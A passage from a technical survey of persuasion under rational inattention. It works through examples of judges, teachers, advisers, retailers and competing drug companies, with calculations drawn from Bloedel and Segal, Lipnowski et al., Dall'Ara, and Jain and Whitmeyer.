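At λ = 0.25, out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 25 who are guilty and 16 who are innocent, and acquits 5 who are guilty. She makes 21 mistakes, compared with 30 when attention is free, because the prosecutor has to improve his evidence to get her to read it.

The improvement more than covers her costs. Each g she recognises is worth the same to her, 2 × 0.615 − 1 = 0.23, but each takes more attention than the one before. The first costs only D(0.615‖0.3), or 0.21 nats, because she can pick out a few g's with a casual look. The last costs D(0.615‖0.08), or 0.92 nats. At 0.25 per nat, that is 0.23, exactly what it is worth. The prosecutor has to make g strong enough to pay for the last one, and the judge keeps the surplus on all the others. Her total gain over acquitting everyone is

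λD(0.3‖p),

which is 0.25 × 0.206 = 0.051 in this case.

This explains why the judge's payoff rises and then falls as λ increases. When λ is close to 0, the prosecutor needs to offer very little to get her attention, so her surplus is small. When λ is close to 1.18, p is close to the prior and she reads hardly anything, so her surplus is again small. Her payoff peaks at about 0.752, when λ is a little over 0.2. Making court files slightly easier to read would never hurt this prosecutor, but it would hurt the judge if λ was already below the value at which her payoff peaks. A large reduction in λ can hurt her even from a higher starting point. For example, if λ fell from 0.5 to 0.05, her payoff would drop from 0.734 to 0.731.

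Her accuracy peaks at a higher λ than her payoff does. She gives the right verdict slightly more often at λ = 0.5 than at 0.25, even though she learns less (about 0.12 nats instead of 0.17). But each nat costs twice as much, so her total attention cost rises from 0.043 to 0.062, and this increase is larger than her gain from better verdicts.

The judge would do better with access to all the facts. At λ = 0.25, she would read until her belief was 0.018 or 0.982 and convict 29% of defendants, with a payoff of 0.852 instead of 0.751. Jain and Whitmeyer credit Wei with the general result that what the receiver learns from the sender's best signal is strictly less informative than what she would choose to learn from full information. The result applies when the receiver would reject the sender's preferred action at the prior, as the judge would here. If the judge already leaned towards conviction,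 the prosecutor would produce an uninformative file.

The prosecutor gains less from withholding evidence as λ rises. Withholding raises the conviction rate from 29% to 41% at λ = 0.25, but only from 24% to 28% at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 he gains almost nothing, because the judge would read so little of a complete file that there isn't much to withhold.

Residual variance gives a similar pattern, except that the judge is willing to read proof of innocence in full when λ is low enough. As λ rises to about 0.41, the prosecutor keeps the judge's belief after i at 0 and raises only her belief after g, from 0.5 to 0.7. All the guilty are still convicted in that range, whereas under entropy some of them go free at any positive λ. The judge's payoff still rises and then falls.

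### Submitting the evidence in instalments

So far the prosecutor has had one chance to persuade. Zhang (2024), in *Receiver Inattention and Persuading to Be Persuaded*, asks whether a sender can get around inattention by trying again.

In Zhang's example, a founder asks an investor for money during an elevator ride. Both think the business has a 50% chance of success, and the investor will invest if he thinks the chance is at least 60%. If he could process any pitch without effort, the best one would persuade him five times in six, but it is too complicated for the elevator. Two shorter pitches, A and B, are possible. Both give a favourable impression of 20% of bad businesses. A also does so for 80% of good businesses, and B for 60%.

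If the founder has only one attempt, A is better, since it succeeds 50% of the time and B only 40%. But if A fails, the investor's belief drops to 0.2, and neither pitch can raise it to 0.6. If B fails, his belief is still 1/3, and a second conversation using A succeeds 40% of the time. Starting with B therefore succeeds 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of the time overall.

When attention is free, the sender gains nothing from a second attempt, because he can convey everything in the first. When attention isn't free, Zhang finds that even unlimited attempts don't raise the success rate to the level the sender could achieve with free attention.

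The judge's inattention also means that the prosecutor could gain from submitting a second file. At λ = 0.25, she still assigns an 8% probability of guilt to a defendant whose first file produced i, which is above the 1.8% at which she would stop reading. If the prosecutor could then submit another file, he would convict about 7% of these defendants and raise the overall conviction rate from 41% to 45%. This assumes that she treats the first file as if it were the last, and she might read it differently if she expected a second.

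### When inattention helps the persuader

The judge who gathers her own evidence and the judge who pays to read the prosecutor's respond to λ in opposite ways. At λ = 1, the judge who gathers her own evidence acts at once only if her belief is at most 0.27 or at least 0.73. The judge who pays to read never reads closely enough to move her belief below 0.27 or above 0.73.

| Price λ | Convictions if she pays to read | Convictions if she can gather her own | Her payoff if she pays to read | Her payoff if she can gather her own |
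|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 30% | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 41% | 31% | 0.751 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 34% | 0.734 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 7% | 41% | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| 2 | 0% | 48% | 0.700 | 0.818 |

A reader's limits set the maximum the prosecutor can get her to learn, while a checker's limits set the minimum he has to tell her. As λ rises, both limits move towards 0.5, so he has fewer ways to persuade the reader but can hide more from the checker. Costly attention therefore hurts a persuader who needs people to read his evidence and helps one who fears they will check it. In the courtroom, the prosecutor is better off with the reader when λ is below about 0.41 and with the checker when it is above.

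Many receivers can do both. If the judge could gather any evidence herself at the same cost per nat as reading the file, she would not need the file. She would learn as much as she would from full disclosure, and the prosecutor would win convictions in 29%, 24% and 7% of cases at λ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. That is worse for him than facing either judge in the table. Predicting the effect of cheaper attention therefore requires knowing whether reading or checking is getting cheaper. Better summaries of the prosecutor's files would lower the cost of reading, and a public forensic laboratory would lower the cost of checking.

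### When the reader also pays for noise

In the calculations so far, the judge pays only for what she learns about guilt, which may understate the work of reading. To find out which result a file contains, she has to take in everything that determined the result, including the noise the prosecutor built into his investigation. In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) include all of this information in the receiver's cost.

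Call the state S, the sender's result X and the receiver's perception of that result M. She can learn about S only through X, and she chooses how closely M follows X before she sees it. Her cost is proportional to the mutual information between X and M, which has two parts:

I(X;M) = I(S;M) + I(X;M|S).

The first part is what she learns about the state, the only part that had a cost in the earlier calculations. The second is what she learns about the result beyond what the state explains.

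The prosecutor's best investigation when attention is free shows how large the second part can be. It gives an innocent defendant result g at random, with probability 3/7. A judge who reads the file completely learns 0.195 nats about guilt and 0.478 nats about the outcome of this randomization, for a total of 0.673. Completely reading a file that simply stated the truth would take only 0.611 nats, so under this cost the truthful file is easier to read.

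*Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Bloedel and Segal, 2021) distinguishes between communication, where the receiver learns about the sender's signal, and delegated information acquisition, where she learns directly about the state. A judge reading a laboratory report has to process the noise in the report too, so the larger cost, that of learning about the signal, seems right for her. A customer in a showroom, where the seller decides which features she can inspect, is closer to learning about the product directly.

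### Solving for the file under the larger cost

With this cost, the judge never reads a file in full if both results are possible, so the prosecutor can't limit himself to files that get her complete attention. The usual shortcut in persuasion problems, treating each result as a recommended action that the receiver follows, fails here because the judge sometimes misses or ignores the recommendation.

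Her behaviour still has a simple form. Let P be her overall probability of convicting, averaged over all files, and let x be the probability of guilt that a given result supports. The standard formula for a choice under an entropy cost says that she convicts after that result with probability

P e^((2x−1)/λ) / (P e^((2x−1)/λ) + 1 − P).

This probability is never exactly 0 or 1. Plotted against x, it is S-shaped and steepest where the judge is equally likely to convict or acquit. It depends on P, and its average over all the results has to equal P. If the prosecutor produces more convincing evidence in general, P rises, and the judge becomes more likely to convict after every result. The prosecutor therefore can't treat her responses as fixed when he designs the investigation. Bloedel and Segal make this point about the binary-state case.

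For the prosecutor, the best file has one result that proves innocence and another that supports some belief h. The first result occurs in a share 1 − 0.3/h of cases and the second in the rest. Solving for P gives

P = (0.3/h) / (1 − e^(−1/λ)) − (1 − 0.3/h) / (e^((2h−1)/λ) − 1),

and he picks the h that makes P largest. If P would be negative, the judge doesn't read the file.

| Price λ | Belief after g, paying for guilt only | Belief g supports, paying for noise too | Convictions, guilt only | Convictions, noise too |
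|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 50% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 41% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 7% | 7% |

The prosecutor must provide stronger evidence than before at every value of λ. Once λ exceeds about 0.41, he does best to reveal the whole truth. Any noise he adds to win a few more convictions gives the judge less reason to read the file, and he loses more from her inattention than he gains from the noise.

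The judge is better off when she bears a cost for noise as well as for what she learns about guilt. At λ = 0.25, her payoff after costs is 0.780 with the cost for noise and 0.751 without it. At λ = 0.5, the payoffs are 0.758 and 0.734. For any given file, the larger cost can only hurt her, but the prosecutor responds with a less noisy file, and she gains more from this than she loses from the larger cost.

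These results agree with Bloedel and Segal's for the case of two states and a sender who wants the same action in both. The sender provides more information than he would if attention were free, to attract the receiver's attention. The 2021 version of their paper adds that higher attention costs tend to lead to more informative disclosure, though not in every case.

### Detail that leads to mistakes

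With more than two states, conflict can also lead the sender to provide a lot of detail about the states in which he and the receiver want different things, because a receiver with limited attention will get some of those cases wrong. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer that maximises revenue by showing customers detailed information that distracts them and makes them more likely to buy low-quality products.

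Suppose, for example, that a retailer shows each customer one product. In 30% of cases the product is excellent and worth 1 to her, net of its price. In 35% it is mediocre and worth −0.2, and in 35% it is terrible and worth −1. The price of attention, λ, is 1. The retailer could label products only as excellent or not, or publish enough detail to distinguish all three kinds.

| Out of 100 customers | Simple label | Full detail |
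|---|---|---|
| Buy an excellent product | 15 | 16 |
| Buy a mediocre product | 6 | 9 |
| Buy a terrible product | 6 | 5 |
| Total purchases | 26 | 30 |
| Average payoff after attention costs | 0.023 | 0.032 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

With the simple label, products that aren't excellent have an average value of −0.6, so the customer is fairly careful to avoid them. With full detail, she learns that a mediocre product is only just not worth buying, so she puts less effort into avoiding it and buys more of them by mistake. She buys slightly fewer terrible products, but the retailer still benefits overall. If reading the description took no effort, the retailer would instead give the same description to all the excellent and mediocre products and about two-thirds of the terrible ones. The customer would be just willing to buy a product with that description,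 and would buy 88% of the time.

The S-shaped curve explains the general pattern. It is convex for products the customer probably won't buy, so the retailer sells more on average by giving detail, which spreads out the customer's beliefs. It is concave for products she probably will buy, so the retailer does better by grouping them together. Dall'Ara describes the best policy in Bloedel and Segal's 2021 paper as upper censorship, which reveals each state below some cutoff and pools all the states above it. In the example, λ is so high that the retailer has no states to pool. At λ = 0.5, the retailer would sell more by describing excellent and mediocre products the same way than by distinguishing all three kinds.

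In the example, the customer is better off with the detail, even though it distracts her and she makes more mistakes. Under this cost, more detail can make a customer wrong more often, but it can't lower her payoff after costs. She can always read a detailed description as if it were a vaguer one, and doing so never takes more nats than reading the vaguer one. A model in which a sender harms readers by adding irrelevant pages needs a different cost, one that readers can't avoid by ignoring those pages.

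### How far the results reach

The 2021 version of Bloedel and Segal's paper characterises the best disclosure when the sender commits to his signal and the receiver chooses between two actions, with a mutual-information cost of attention. It uses a first-order approach, which replaces comparing every way the receiver could pay attention with a condition that her best choice satisfies. In the courtroom example, this condition was that her responses average to P.

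In the 2019 presentation, the receiver's payoff from acting is the state, which can take any value in an interval, and her payoff from not acting is 0. The sender gets a fixed benefit α if the receiver acts, plus β times the receiver's payoff, not counting her attention costs. The prosecutor corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0. With α = 0 and β = 1, the two parties want the same decision, and the sender may still want to withhold some information, but only to direct the receiver's attention.

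The distraction result is more tentative than the result about attracting attention. According to the 2021 abstract, the sender "may also distract" the receiver when their preferences are misaligned, which leaves open how often he does. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor never distracts the judge, because there is only one kind of innocent defendant and so no detail to add about innocence. If the judge had to assess the strength of each case on a scale, a prosecutor could describe the weak cases in detail and expect her to convict in some that fall just short of the standard for conviction.

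## Deciding what to withhold when sender and receiver want the same decision

The prosecutor and the retailer withhold or arrange information to get a decision the receiver would not have wanted. A sender may also withhold information when he wants the same decision as the receiver. A teacher wants her students to do well in an exam and a doctor wants his patient to choose the right treatment, but the students have to study the material and the patient has to read the leaflet. The sender in this section has exactly the same payoff as the receiver, except that hers is reduced by the effort of paying attention. He would like her to learn more than she chooses to, and he can influence her only by deciding what is available to read.

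Courts do something similar when they exclude evidence. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2022), in *Optimal Attention Management*, cite a 2012 model by Benjamin Lester, Nicola Persico and Ludo Visschers in which a judge decides which evidence a jury may consider, and the jury then spends effort examining some of it. In some of that model's examples, excluding evidence reduces sentencing errors.

### Why one issue is not enough

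In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) prove that full disclosure is "universally optimal", meaning optimal for every decision and every specification of preferences in their model, if and only if there is a single issue. An issue is a dimension of the receiver's belief. With n states, n − 1 probabilities describe a belief, so there are n − 1 issues. Guilt or innocence is therefore one issue, while a question whose answer may be true, false or uncertain involves two. With two or more issues, full disclosure may still be best for a particular decision, but there are always some for which it isn't.

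The judge example illustrates the argument for two states. Suppose a court clerk, who wants only the right verdict, decides what goes into the file, and the judge loses λ units of utility for each nat she learns about guilt. Like the prosecutor, the clerk only has to consider files that the judge will read in full and that have at most two results.

A graph can show the judge's payoff, after attention costs, at each belief she might hold. With a complete file, she would learn until she reached one of two beliefs, p* or q*, where a straight line resting on top of the graph touches it. An edited file that she would read in full cannot take her to a belief p below p*. If it did, and its other result led her to q, the line joining the graph at p and q would be below the resting line at p and no higher than it at q. It would then also be below the resting line at p*, where the graph touches that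 line, so the judge could do better by blurring the edited file so that she sometimes stopped at p*. That means she wouldn't read it in full. The same reasoning rules out a belief above q*.

Any file that she reads in full therefore leaves her belief between p* and q*, and she learns no more from it than she would have from the complete file, so the clerk can't help her by leaving anything out. At λ = 0.25, she gives the right verdict 98% of the time with the complete file and 79% of the time with the prosecutor's.

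Bloedel and Segal reach the same conclusion for two states under a different attention cost, one that includes the work of reading noise. They also give examples with three or more states and only two actions in which full disclosure is strictly worse than withholding something. When there are several issues, the receiver decides which to learn about as well as how much to learn, and the sender may disagree with her choice.

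### A student who learns the wrong thing

Lipnowski and colleagues (2022) work out what to withhold in an example with a teacher and a student. The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student can give any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to the squared distance between her answer and the correct one. Her best answer is therefore the average value of the correct answer, given what she believes.

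Her attention cost is λ times the squared distance between her beliefs before and after studying. On average, this equals λ times the fall in residual variance, so λ has the same meaning as before. The teacher cares only about marks.

Whether the student bothers to tell two groups of questions apart depends on a simple comparison. Suppose she splits a pile of questions into parts with shares w and 1 − w. The marks she loses fall by w(1 − w) times the squared difference between her answers to the two parts. Residual variance falls by w(1 − w) times the squared distance between her two beliefs, which is the sum of the squared differences in the three probabilities. The common factor cancels, so the split is worth making if

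(difference in answers)² ≥ λ × (distance between beliefs)².

For telling true questions from false ones, the left side is 2² = 4 and the squared distance is 2, so she will do it at any λ up to 2. For telling true questions from uncertain ones, the squared distance is still 2 but the left side is only 1, so she will do it only if λ is at most 0.5. When a lesson sorts questions under more than two headings, Lipnowski and colleagues show that it is enough to order the headings by the answers they lead to and compare neighbouring ones, as long as no heading's belief is an average of the others'.

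Suppose the three answers are equally common and λ is between 0.5 and 2. If the teacher discloses everything, the student learns only which way each question leans. She puts all the true questions in one pile and all the false ones in another, splits the uncertain ones evenly between them, and answers 2/3 for the first pile and −2/3 for the second. She loses 1/9 of a mark on each true or false question and 4/9 on each uncertain one, an average of 0.222 for every λ in this range.

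### Downplaying and exaggerating

The teacher would also like her to recognise the uncertain questions. At λ = 0.75, he can do this by listing 17% of the true questions and 17% of the false ones as uncertain. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "downplaying the state".

The student still answers 0 to questions listed as uncertain, because the true and false ones hidden among them cancel out. But her belief about such a question is now closer to her belief about one listed as true. If a share s of the questions listed as uncertain really are uncertain, the squared distance between the two beliefs is ½ + 3s²/2, which falls from 2 to 4/3 as s falls from 1 to 0.745. At λ = 0.75, the attention cost in the comparison is then 1, equal to the benefit, so she is just willing to read the whole lesson.

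The student now loses a full mark on each hidden question and nothing on the others, so her average loss is 0.114 instead of 0.222. She also learns more than twice as much as she would from full disclosure. Lipnowski and colleagues compare this to Dezső Szalay's earlier work on delegation, in which restricting a person's choices gives them a reason to gather information. Here, after the lesson, the student has only three sensible answers, −1, 0 and 1, and can no longer hedge at 2/3 by ignoring the uncertain questions.

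As λ rises, the teacher has to hide more of the true and false questions, and eventually he does better to exaggerate, which means listing uncertain questions as true or false. The change occurs at a price that depends on the mix of questions. Let r be the share of uncertain questions divided by the sum of that share and twice the share of the rarer definite answer. The best lesson is then as follows:

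- For λ up to 0.5, disclose everything.
- From 0.5 to 2/(1 + ¾(1 + r)²), downplay by just enough to keep the student reading.
- From there to 2/(1 + 3r²), list every uncertain question under the rarer of the two definite answers.
- From there to 2, divide the uncertain questions between the two definite answers, by just enough to keep her reading.
- Above 2, nothing works, because she won't even learn to tell true from false.

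With equally common answers, r is 1/3 and the two middle thresholds are 6/7 (about 0.86) and 1.5. If 60% of the questions are uncertain and the rest are evenly split, the thresholds fall to 0.68 and 0.96. Downplaying then becomes unattractive sooner because diluting a larger share of uncertain questions takes more hidden questions.

The table uses equally common answers. Learning is the average fall in residual variance, which is 0.667 if the student learns everything.

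| Price λ | Teacher's best lesson | Marks lost, best lesson | Marks lost, full disclosure | Learning, best lesson | Learning, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Everything | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 7% of true and false listed as uncertain | 0.045 | 0.222 | 0.585 | 0.222 |
| 0.75 | 17% of true and false listed as uncertain | 0.114 | 0.222 | 0.482 | 0.222 |
| 1 | All uncertain listed as true | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
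| 1.75 | 83% of uncertain listed as true, 17% as false | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Above 2 | Makes no difference | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

When λ rises past 6/7, the teacher switches abruptly from downplaying to exaggerating. The student's mistakes become smaller but more common, and her average loss stays at 1/6 of a mark per question. Just below 6/7, the teacher hides nearly a quarter of the true and false questions, or one question in six overall, and the student loses a full mark on each. Just above it, he lists all the uncertain questions as true. She answers ½ to everything on that list, so she loses a quarter of a mark on two questions out of three.

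If the teacher kept downplaying beyond that point, he would have to hide more questions to keep her attention. The exaggerated lesson needs no adjustment until λ reaches 1.5, because its two lists lead to answers that are 1.5 apart (a squared difference of 2.25), while the squared distance between the beliefs is 1.5. The optimal lesson switches abruptly from one to the other at λ = 6/7, the only value at which mixtures of the two are optimal.

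The best lesson leaves no room for underestimating λ. If the teacher designs it for λ = 0.75 and the true value is even slightly higher, the student stops separating the questions listed as uncertain and splits them between her other two piles. Those piles then contain some questions with the opposite answer, so she loses about 0.36 marks on average, compared with 0.222 under full disclosure. Designing the lesson for λ = 0.8 would be safer and raise the average loss only from 0.114 to 0.138. A teacher who has little idea of λ might do better by disclosing everything.

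Quadratic costs and benefits make the example solvable because the comparison between them stays the same along the line between two beliefs. Other functions would give different thresholds. The theorem guarantees only that withholding helps in some problems with more than one issue.

### When to give the boss a plain recommendation

Bloedel and Segal ask whether an adviser should give the boss "all the details" or just an "executive summary". The boss approves or rejects a project, and receives its value, which may be negative, only if she approves it. The adviser agrees with her about which projects to approve but doesn't take her attention cost into account.

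The best policy combines the two formats. Bloedel explains that the adviser gives a definitive recommendation in extreme states, where the right decision is clear and a mistake would do a lot of harm, and full information in intermediate states, where the project is close to break-even. In the 2021 abstract, which classifies states by their stakes, the sender pools states with intermediate and high stakes and fully reveals those with low stakes.

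A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, −1, −2 or −4, and attention costs the boss 1 per nat. Since good and bad projects are symmetric, she approves half of them overall. When a message implies that v is at stake, she makes the wrong decision with probability 1/(1 + e^v), by the formula for choice under an entropy cost. The adviser can disclose each value, recommend only approval or rejection, or disclose the values 1 and −1 and give only a recommendation on the rest, which then implies average stakes of 3.

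| | Full detail | Detail on small stakes, recommendation on the rest | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions when 1 is at stake | 27% | 27% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions when 2 is at stake | 12% | 5% | 9% |
| Wrong decisions when 4 is at stake | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Average loss from mistakes | 0.193 | 0.184 | 0.206 |
| Attention (nats) | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Boss's payoff after attention costs | 0.626 | 0.610 | 0.566 |

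With full detail, the boss is very careful when 4 is at stake and rather careless when 2 is. The mixed format hides the difference, so she treats both as if 3 were at stake. She makes a few more mistakes on the biggest projects but many fewer on the medium ones, and her total attention rises. As Bloedel describes, withholding detail about extreme states makes the receiver attend more closely to medium-stakes ones, which improves her decisions overall.

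More attention doesn't always lead to better decisions, however. The boss is most attentive when she gets only recommendations, but much of her attention goes to projects where little is at stake. She can't tell which projects those are, and their presence makes every recommendation seem less important. If the adviser describes the low-stakes projects separately, the boss can be careless about them while staying careful about the rest.

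### Fixed capacity, shared effort and broken promises

These reasons for withholding depend on the receiver choosing how much attention to give. Bloedel and Segal point out that if she has a fixed capacity that takes no effort to use, full disclosure is always best again, whatever the number of states and actions. Like the retailer's customer, she can read a full message as if it were an edited one, without using more of her capacity. And since she has no effort to avoid, she makes the choice the sender would have made for her.

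Suppose the student's attention is free but she can reduce residual variance by at most 0.482, the amount she learned from the downplayed lesson at λ = 0.75. With that lesson, she would again lose 0.114 marks per question. Given all the information, she could study 59% of the questions completely and learn only which way the rest lean, losing 0.092 marks per question. A well-meaning sender therefore needs to know, before simplifying a document, whether its readers stop because they run out of time or because they decide that reading further isn't worth the effort.

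A sender who gives the receiver's effort the same weight as the receiver does also has no reason to withhold anything, because the two then have the same objective and full disclosure gives the receiver the most to choose from. After subtracting the effort of attention, the student's payoff at λ = 0.75 is −0.389 with full disclosure and −0.476 with the downplayed lesson, so the downplayed lesson raises her marks but leaves her worse off by her own reckoning. A teacher who gave the student's effort more than about 56% of the weight the student gives it would prefer full disclosure to that lesson. The case for withholding is therefore paternalistic, and is easier to make where the receiver's decisions also affect other people or where she undervalues her own future results.

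The sender must also be able to commit. Bloedel and Segal find that without commitment, a sender with the same material interests as the receiver can truthfully convey at most the sign of the state, which here is whether the project is worth approving. This is because he is tempted to exaggerate in the ordinary sense, whereas the teacher's exaggeration is part of a lesson plan the student knows about.

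If the boss believed the adviser's figures, an adviser with a project worth 1 would claim that it was worth 4. The boss would then take more care over the decision, which would cut her chance of wrongly rejecting the project from 27% to 2% and take no effort from the adviser. Advisers with projects worth 2 would do the same, so the boss would learn to ignore the figures. She could still believe the recommendation itself, since an adviser who wants the right decision gains nothing by recommending the wrong one.

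The adviser and the boss end up with the outcome in the last column of the table, where the average loss from mistakes is 0.206 and the boss's payoff is 0.566. Both would be better off with full detail, but the adviser can't provide it credibly unless something prevents him from inflating the figures.

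## Receivers who may not look, rival senders, and evidence made harder to read

The judge, the student and the boss each depended on a single sender and could read as closely as they liked. Many audiences are different. A television viewer, for example, can only watch an advertisement or look away, can turn to a competitor's advertisement, and may find that one of the companies has put the important part in small print.

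### A fee for opening the file

In Dall'Ara's model, the receiver's only choice about attention is her effort, the probability that she sees the evidence at all. The sender therefore has to influence both whether she looks (the extensive margin) and what she does once she has looked (the intensive margin).

The effort doesn't depend on what the evidence contains. Checking a news feed takes the same effort whether or not it contains any news, whereas under an entropy cost, reading something uninformative takes no effort.

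In the courtroom example, suppose the judge pays a fixed fee F to open the prosecutor's file and can then read it without effort. The prosecutor still wants every guilty defendant to produce result g. If the judge convicts a share P of all defendants, that share consists of 0.3 who are guilty and P − 0.3 who are innocent, so her gain over acquitting everyone is 0.3 − (P − 0.3) = 0.6 − P. She opens the file only if this gain is at least F. The prosecutor's best conviction rate is therefore 0.6 − F for F up to 0.3. Above that, the judge wouldn't open even a file that fully revealed who was guilty.

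At a fee of 0.1, the prosecutor gets 50% of defendants convicted and the judge is right 80% of the time. Her payoff after the fee is 0.7, the same as if she acquitted everyone without opening the file. It stays at 0.7 whatever the fee, because with a single fee the prosecutor can set the value of the whole file equal to the cost of opening it. The judge who paid by the nat did better because only the last unit of her attention had to be barely worth its cost.

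### When the sender doesn't know who is looking

In Dall'Ara's main model, only the receiver knows how costly attention is for her (λ) and the value of her outside option (c). Suppose a seller advertises a product whose quality, θ, lies between 0 and 1. A customer gets θ if she buys and c if she doesn't.

Let Δ(c) be the amount that seeing the evidence would improve her decision, on average. She chooses her effort e to maximise

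eΔ(c) − λk(e),

where k(e) describes how the burden grows with effort. Because e multiplies Δ(c), more useful evidence raises the return to effort, and more effort raises the benefit she gets from better evidence. Economists call this property supermodularity. It implies that a more informative advertisement never leads anyone to look less.

The value Δ(c) is highest for a customer whose outside option equals the product's average quality. Customers with much better or much worse alternatives already know what to do, so at any given λ, the customers who look are those with intermediate alternatives.

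Dall'Ara proves that if outside options cluster around a single most common value, upper censorship with a cutoff quality t is again one of the seller's best signals. The March 2026 revision keeps the result that the sender censors favourable states.

The reason is an S-shaped curve like the one for the retailer's customer, but this one comes from differences between customers. The share of attentive customers who buy when they expect quality x is the share whose outside option is below x, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. As before, the seller gains from giving detail where the curve is getting steeper and from pooling where it is flattening. Pooling also reduces attention only a little. A customer whose outside option is below t would buy at every pooled quality, so the advertisement is worth as much to her as full disclosure, and only customers with outside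 options above t have less reason to look.

### A worked example with uniform quality

Suppose every quality from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and looking costs every customer the same λ. The density of outside options, g, rises linearly from 0 at c = 0 to a peak at c = 0.64, then falls linearly to 0 at c = 1. G(c) is the share of customers with an outside option below c.

A customer who sees the message "above t" expects a quality of (1 + t)/2. The choosiest customer who still finds it worthwhile to look has an outside option of

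c̄ = (1 + t)/2 − λ/(1 − t).

If the seller raises t slightly, he loses sales at the quality he no longer pools, to customers with outside options between t and c̄. But the pooled message now stands for better products, so some choosier customers start to look and buy. The loss and the gain balance when

G(c̄) − G(t) = (c̄ − t) × g(c̄).

| Price of looking λ | Cutoff t | Outside options of those who look | Purchases, best signal | Purchases, full disclosure |
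|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | up to 0.70 | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.69 | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.67 | 43.7% | 43.5% |
| 0.065 | reveals everything | 0.36 to 0.64 | 41.5% | 41.5% |

Without any evidence, 39.1% of customers would buy. As looking becomes more burdensome, the seller must disclose more to keep the choosier customers' attention, and he gains less from censorship. Dall'Ara proves a narrower version of this as a general result. When the burden is proportional to effort and all customers share the same λ, the seller discloses more if the burden is small than if there is none. Dall'Ara likens this to Matysková and Montes's model with two states and two actions, but the comparison seems backwards, since their sender discloses more when the receiver's burden falls.

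Dall'Ara shows that the seller can't do better by asking each customer about her alternatives and showing her a tailored advertisement. Customers would give whatever answer got them the most useful advertisement, and the seller could get the same attention and purchases from a single advertisement that was as useful to each customer as the best of the tailored ones. This result doesn't apply to a platform that already knows each customer's alternatives from her browsing history, because it doesn't have to rely on her answers.

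Some senders also value attention itself. A government that owns a television channel, for example, may want viewers both to support it and to watch the advertisements. Dall'Ara finds that such a sender can do better with two pooled messages than with one. The government still reveals the worst states but pools the rest into a middle group and a top group. The extra message lets it separately adjust how many people watch and how many it persuades.

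### Two companies and one doctor

A customer who can turn to a rival firm is harder to keep uninformed. Jain and Whitmeyer study two companies, A and B, that sell different drugs for the same condition. Each drug works with probability μ, independently of the other. A doctor has to prescribe one of them and gets a payoff of 1 if it works. Each company chooses what to publish about its own drug, and the doctor reads about one drug and then decides whether to read about the other. Moving her belief about a drug from μ to x lowers her payoff by k(x − μ)², so the average loss is k times the variance of her final belief.

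Jain and Whitmeyer solve the doctor's problem in two stages, but there is a shortcut. Let x and y be her final beliefs about A and B. She prescribes the drug with the higher belief, which equals the average of x and y plus half the gap between them. Since her beliefs average to μ, her expected payoff before costs is μ plus half the expected gap. Under the quadratic cost, her total spending on attention is k times the expected squared gap, however she divides her reading between the drugs. A gap of d is therefore worth

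d/2 − kd²

to her, which is highest when d = 1/(4k). She doesn't mind which company's research she reads, as long as she ends up with a gap of that size.

Suppose that k = 1 and μ = 0.5, so she wants a gap of 0.25, and that B publishes everything.

| What A publishes | Doctor's belief about A | Doctor's belief about B | A prescribed | Doctor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5625 |
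| A little | 0.4 | 0.15 or 0.65 | 50% | 0.5625 |
| | 0.6 | 0.35 or 0.85 | | |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 50% | 0.5625 |

(In the first row the doctor reads about A first and stops there.)

If A withholds anything, the doctor makes up for it by reading more about B and ends up just as well informed about which drug is better. Withholding doesn't change A's share of prescriptions, so A has no reason to do it, and neither does B. Full disclosure by both is therefore an equilibrium, and the doctor learns as much as she would if she controlled what they published.

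A company without a rival sender would withhold some evidence. Suppose B has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%. If B's maker publishes everything, A gets 30% of prescriptions whatever A's maker publishes. But if B is an old drug with nothing left to learn about it, the doctor can't make up for what A's maker withholds by reading about B. A then gets 30% if its maker publishes everything and 37% if its maker publishes only enough to move her belief that A works to 0.38 or 0.70.

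The argument works only if one company's research can create the whole gap by itself. Jain and Whitmeyer show that full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium only if k is above 1/2 and μ is between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). When k is too low to meet these conditions, attention takes so little effort that the doctor wants to learn from both companies, so neither is a perfect substitute for the other and each can gain by withholding. As k rises, the doctor can get all the information she wants for a wider range of priors.

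This is only one possible outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which both companies publish nothing. If the doctor can't see what a company has published until she starts to read, and she expects to find nothing, she doesn't look, so neither company gains by publishing. Full disclosure also looks fragile. In the table, A gets the same share whether it publishes everything or nothing, so even a small cost of publishing would make it prefer to publish nothing.

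Jain and Whitmeyer also consider the case where the effort of reading depends on what a company publishes, and a less informative company is harder to learn from. Full disclosure can still be an equilibrium, because the doctor can skip the difficult material and read the rival's. But competition can also encourage obscurity. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, cites models by Chris Wilson and by Glenn Ellison and Alexander Wolitzky in which companies selling the same product make their prices harder to find because they compete.

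### Too many senders

In Persson's model, competition for attention can leave a consumer knowing less. The model builds on work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole that treats communication as a joint effort. The chance that a consumer learns whether a product suits her depends on the seller's effort to explain it and on the attention she gives him, and each makes the other more productive. Her attention is limited, so listening more to one seller means listening less to the others.

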